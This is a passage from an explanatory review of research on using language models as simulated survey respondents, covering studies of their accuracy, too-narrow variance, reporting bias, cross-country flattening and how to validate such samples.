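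In a harder test, the researchers gave GPT-3 eleven of a person's survey answers and had it predict a twelfth. They then compared how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the real and simulated samples, and found a close match. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) re-examines this result with different set-ups. The correlation between the human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, so a researcher's conclusion about how well the simulation worked could have depended on which set-up they tried.

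A silicon sample is evidence about the public only if *P*(*V* | *B*) is accurate for the group and question being studied. If the model's answers for rural widows are wrong, for example, including rural widows in the right proportion doesn't correct them.

### Attitudes that go together

Americans who want the government to prioritise climate change also tend to think that more guns are bad for society, though the two subjects have little to do with each other. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (Ma and Powell, 2025) tests whether GPT-4o reproduces such links. Ma and Powell had 376 Americans rate 64 statements on a five-point scale. For every pair of statements, they gave the model one possible rating of the first and asked it to predict the same person's rating of the second.

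The model's correlations between statements tracked the human ones closely (*r* = 0.77). The match was nearly as good for pairs with little similarity in meaning (0.72), so the model wasn't just matching similar wording.

The model's correlations were also much too strong. Correlations between people's answers ranged from −0.65 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's clustered near −1 and 1. The method probably explains some of this, because each GPT-4o correlation rests on only five predictions, one for each possible answer to the first statement. If those predictions are 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is 0.87 even though they differ by at most one point. People who give the same answer to the first statement still differ on the second, which weakens their correlation.

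The study therefore supports using a model to guess which attitudes go together, but not how strongly. The result applies to the whole public only if people who write little link their attitudes in the same way as people who write a lot. This sample can't establish that, since the participants came from an online panel, averaged 37 years old, and were 53% Democrats.

### Putting unwritten rules into words

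Bao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Should be Used to Surface the Unwritten Code*, make the more ambitious proposal that researchers could use models to state openly the stereotypes and rules of thumb that people follow without admitting it. This could work because models absorb them. Their test case is peer review, in which scientists score each other's papers.

Researchers collected 26,731 papers submitted to 46 conferences and had a model read summaries of 50 pairs in which one paper had scored much higher than the other. The model proposed five reasons for the difference. The researchers checked those reasons against 5,000 pairs, picked 50 pairs that none of the reasons explained, and asked the model for five more. After four rounds, the 20 reasons covered 97% of the pairs.

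When Bao and colleagues asked the model what makes a paper strong without showing it any papers, it gave respectable answers such as theoretical rigour. The reasons that explained the most pairs of papers were more often about storytelling and how a paper connects to other research. Reviewers' written comments resembled the respectable answers (a correlation of 0.49) but not the reasons that explained the scores (−0.14). The researchers conclude that reviewers reward good storytelling but avoid saying so.

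Storytelling may raise scores, but it could also go with high scores without causing them, since strong papers tend to be both better written and more rigorous. The model also judged summaries written by GPT-4o, which may show a paper's story better than the soundness of its proofs. If each correlation is calculated across the 20 reasons, the correlation of −0.14 can't be distinguished from zero.

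The reviewers' scores recorded what they decided, separate from what they wrote, so researchers could test the model's suggestions against them. Using the method on society at large would require similar records, such as which applicants employers hired. Without them, a researcher would have only the model's guess at an unwritten rule.

### Reporting bias

All these proposals depend on some connection between what people write and what they think or do. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) questioned the assumption that how often people write about something reflects how often it happens. Hardly anyone writes that they locked the front door this morning, but many people write about burglaries. Counting sentences could therefore make burglaries seem more common than locked doors.

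Opinions have the same problem. Suppose that 9,500 of 10,000 people think the tap water is safe and 1% of them write about it, while the other 500 think it is poisoned and 40% of them write about it. If each writer produces one text, the majority produces 95 texts and the minority produces 200, so 68% of the texts express the view of 5% of the people.

More generally, let *q* be the share of people who hold a view, and suppose they are *k* times as likely to write about the subject as everyone else. Then

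(texts for the view) / (texts against it) = *k* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

The same 68% of texts can therefore come from very different populations.

| How likely holders of the view are to write, compared with others | Share of people who hold it |
|---|---|
| One fifth as likely | 91% |
| Equally likely | 68% |
| 5 times as likely | 30% |
| 40 times as likely | 5% |

A larger corpus would only make the 68% figure more precise. To work out what people think, a researcher also needs *k*, which the texts don't contain.

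Silicon sampling corrects the mix of backgrounds but doesn't remove this bias, because within each background the model has still learned mostly from people who chose to write. If retired farmers who post about politics are angrier than those who don't, the simulated retired farmers will probably be too angry.

Reporting bias is most severe for normalised views, since people rarely state them. But such views can still leave traces in sentences that depend on them, and a model could learn them from those sentences. For example, people rarely write that a person is bigger than a pencil, but many write about putting a pencil in a pocket. Such sentences can show that their writers made an assumption, but not how many people share it.

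### Too little disagreement

*Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated respondents on the same election survey that Argyle and colleagues used. The researchers gave ChatGPT 3.5 the backgrounds of 7,530 participants from 2016 and 2020, 30 times each, and asked it to rate warmth towards groups such as Muslims and conservatives from 0 to 100.

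Every simulated average was within one standard deviation of the real one, but this is a lenient standard because a standard deviation here is about 20 points. The groups also came out in nearly the same order. The errors were larger within parties. Simulated Democrats rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, and gaps of this kind reached 10 to 20 points.

The simulated answers also varied too little, which could lead a researcher to survey too few people. Bisbee and colleagues illustrate this with a planned survey on whether Americans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. A survey needs fewer people when answers vary less or the change is larger. In the real data, the change was 7.8 points and the standard deviation was 31.4. In the simulated data, they were 12.5 and 16.1. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the researcher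 would need 129 people based on the real data but only 16 based on the simulated data. A survey of 16 people would detect the real change only about 15% of the time.

Some loss of variation is natural if a model gives its best guess for each person. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

Var(*Y*) = Var(average of *Y* for each background) + average of Var(*Y* within each background)

Suppose answers have a standard deviation of 20 and background explains a quarter of the variance. The best possible predictions from background would then have a standard deviation of only 10, because they leave out all the disagreement among people with the same background. A simulated sample should include that disagreement. Bisbee and colleagues tried to capture it by sampling at random from the model's possible answers, but their simulated samples still contained too little of it.

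Social scientists often care more about what correlates with an opinion than about its average. Bisbee and colleagues therefore estimated how age, income, party and other traits relate to warmth towards each group. In the simulated data, 48% of these estimates differed significantly from those in the real data, and 32% of those that differed had the opposite sign. About 15% of all the estimates therefore had the opposite sign, which makes it unwise to rely on any one of them.

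The results also changed over time. The researchers ran the same prompt in April and July 2023, before and after an update to ChatGPT. On average, an answer of 10 in April corresponded to about 27 in July. This drift adds to the variation caused by wording and option order.

### Errors that follow no social group

Earlier work that prompted post-trained models with survey questions had suggested that their answers lean towards those of liberal, educated people. Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, put poll questions to several models and agree with critics that simulated respondents are unreliable, but for a different reason. The models' answers were strongly biased and varied too little, and the direction of the bias changed from topic to topic without matching any social group. They call this machine bias.

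If true, this is a bigger problem for pollsters than a lean towards graduates would be. A pollster whose sample has too many graduates can give the other respondents more weight. But if a model is too liberal on abortion, too conservative on pensions and too religious on schools, no set of weights will correct all three, and a pollster can't predict the error on a fourth topic.

Simulated respondents can also understate the differences between countries. In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked ten models to answer 24 questions about values as an average person from each of 20 countries. The simulated countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale, while the real ones were spread out.

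This crowding can make a model look better than it is. The error was smallest for India, but only because real Indian answers are close to the global average. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide a country's distance from the global average by the model's error for that country. The ratio was 1.99 for the United States, 1.13 for Germany and 0.59 for Bangladesh. If both distances are averages over the same six dimensions, a model that gave the global average for every country would score 1. The real models scored below 1 for 15 of the 20 countries, so for most countries the global average would have been closer to the real answers than the models were.

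*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a more encouraging test on the European Social Survey, in which adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. The two findings are compatible because a model can put countries in roughly the right order and still place them much too close together.

Training a model on survey answers can make its simulated people from different countries even more alike. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, fine-tuned six small open models on answers from 14 countries in the World Values Survey. This raised the models' agreement with real respondents by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. But the average difference between simulated people from different countries, which had ranged from 17.5 to 31.2 points across the models, fell below 11 for every model. The average difference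 between real people was 37.9 points.

The way researchers score agreement rewards a model for always giving the majority's answer. If 60% of a group choose A and 40% choose B, a model that always answers A matches a randomly chosen member 60% of the time, while a model that reproduces the real split matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time.

The 37.9 is a demanding target because it includes disagreements that two people from the same country would also have. Even a model that made the best possible guess from someone's country, age and education would fall short of it. But one version of Gemma 2 scored 0.5, which is too low for a good guess because it means the model gave almost the same answers for Nigerians as for New Zealanders.

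### Predictions made before the survey

A model may match a published survey because its training text included the results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by registering their predictions in July 2026, before a survey of 1,161 residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county began. They gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 people from the previous year's survey and their answers to 258 questions, then had it answer 22 new ones.

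The aim was to help researchers choose questions, so the team tested whether the simulation ranked the 22 questions correctly. To see how well any prediction could do, they also split the real respondents into random halves and compared the halves.

| Questions ranked by | Simulation and people | Two halves of the people |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Spread of answers | 0.31 | 0.92 |
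| Gap between city and county | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gap between Black and white residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Gap between full-time workers and the unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Gap between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The simulation succeeded in predicting which questions would divide the city from the county, doing about as well as half the survey did at predicting the other half. For the average answer, two simple statistical methods that used only the previous year's answers reached correlations of about 0.2, far below the simulation's 0.71. Conservatives and liberals in Baltimore hardly differed on questions about shops and windows, which partly excuses the simulation's failure on ideology. Nothing similar excuses its failure to predict the spread of answers, though fine-tuning on earlier surveys raised that correlation to 0.44.

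A simulation that produces a good ranking can also produce poor estimates. The simulated residents walked a few times a week, while the real ones reported walking a few times a month. The simulation predicted that 64% had opened a window in the past day, but the actual figure was 37.5%.

### Two hours of interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, tested how much information about a person a model needs to predict their survey answers. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, and they also filled in surveys. The latest version of the paper uses Claude Opus 5.5 to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey. The prompt excludes any survey answers that would reveal the one being predicted.

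| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Giving everyone the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Claude with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Claude with the interview | 69.4% |
| Claude with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other participants' answers | 72.6% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

Claude's predictions from demographics alone scored about one point higher than giving everyone the same answer. This is a poor result for the most common kind of simulated respondent, even with a 2026 model. With the interviews and surveys, Claude closed about two thirds of the gap between its demographic predictions and the consistency of people's own answers.

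The richer prompts also reduced the distortions that Bisbee and colleagues had found. The spread of simulated answers rose from 70% to 87% of the spread in real answers. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology fell from 0.57 to 0.38, compared with 0.26 among real people. In five psychology experiments, the typical simulated effect fell from 8.2 to 4.9 times the real one. The simulation ranked the five effects well, but five effects are too few to be strong evidence.

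The extra accuracy came from what participants had said about themselves, so it isn't evidence that the training text already contained their views. But the decision trees needed other participants' answers to the question they were predicting, and Claude did equally well without those answers. It must have used general patterns in how facts about people go together, which supports Ma and Powell's finding with a much newer model.

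### Why other recent tests disagree

Market researchers report some of the best results. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes a method from PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive in which a model writes a free-text opinion of a product and a program converts it into a rating. Across 57 surveys of personal-care products, the method matched people's product rankings about 90% as reliably as surveying people a second time would.

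Verasight, which surveys real people and so has a commercial interest in the answer, reported less favorable results. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns report that a simulation came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump and 1.8 points on voting intentions for Congress. On newer or less prominent questions, it was off by as much as 12.8 points. Pollsters ask about presidential approval constantly, so a model can do well on it by repeating published results.

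These findings conflict less than they seem to, because simulated respondents are better at rankings than at percentages. Bafna and colleagues and the market researchers asked for rankings, while Verasight wanted percentages. Samples simulated with newer models still seem to differ from human ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which uses GPT 5.4, compares a quick way of generating a sample with a slower one. The quick one was at least as good, but both differed meaningfully from the human sample.

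Evidence on political lean is mixed. The Pew Research Center says studies have found that AI estimates represent Republican views less well than Democratic ones and understate disagreement. Park and colleagues also found understated disagreement, but almost no overall lean to the left or right.

### Four claims and how to check them

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) argues that researchers should validate a simulated sample for its intended use. The same applies to any model output offered as evidence about people. Suppose a model often writes that mothers of small children should stay at home. That output could support four different claims, and each needs its own check.

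| Claim | Example | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| What people wrote | Texts of this kind often recommend that mothers stay at home | Similar text that the developers kept out of training |
| What people commonly say | People often say so in everyday life | Recordings of ordinary conversation, or a much broader sample of writing |
| What people believe | Most people in the country agree | A survey of a representative sample |
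| What people do | Most mothers of small children stay at home | A census or employment records |

The claim that a model's output reflects what people write is the easiest to support, because base models are trained to match the frequencies in text. Testing the model on text held out of its training shows whether it learned a general pattern or memorised a few pages. With a post-trained model, the researcher also has to rule out that developers trained it to give that answer.

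A claim about what people commonly say needs evidence from outside published writing. Argyle and colleagues came close to testing such a claim when they had GPT-3 and real people list four words to describe each party's supporters. Readers thought a person had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. This shows that GPT-3 could reproduce how Americans describe their political opponents in a survey, but it doesn't show what they say in everyday conversation.

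Claims about what people believe need survey evidence, as Joseph and Morgan's comparison of word vectors with people's ratings illustrated. Asking a model how a group feels is no substitute, because researchers still need survey data to know which answers to trust. In *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024) asked models questions such as whether Thai people like Chinese people, and compared the answers with polls. GPT-4's answers correlated with the polls at 0.62 for nationalities but only 0.15 for religious groups in the United States. For the same religious groups, the correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was 0.47.

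Claims about behaviour are the furthest from the text, and an accurate picture of someone's attitudes may not help to predict what they do. Park and colleagues had participants play games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The two-hour interviews that had made Claude much better at predicting people's answers about religion and politics did not improve its predictions of their choices in these games. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions were off by 0.27 on average with demographics alone and by 0.29 with the interviews and surveys, while predicting the average choice for everyone was off by 0.28.
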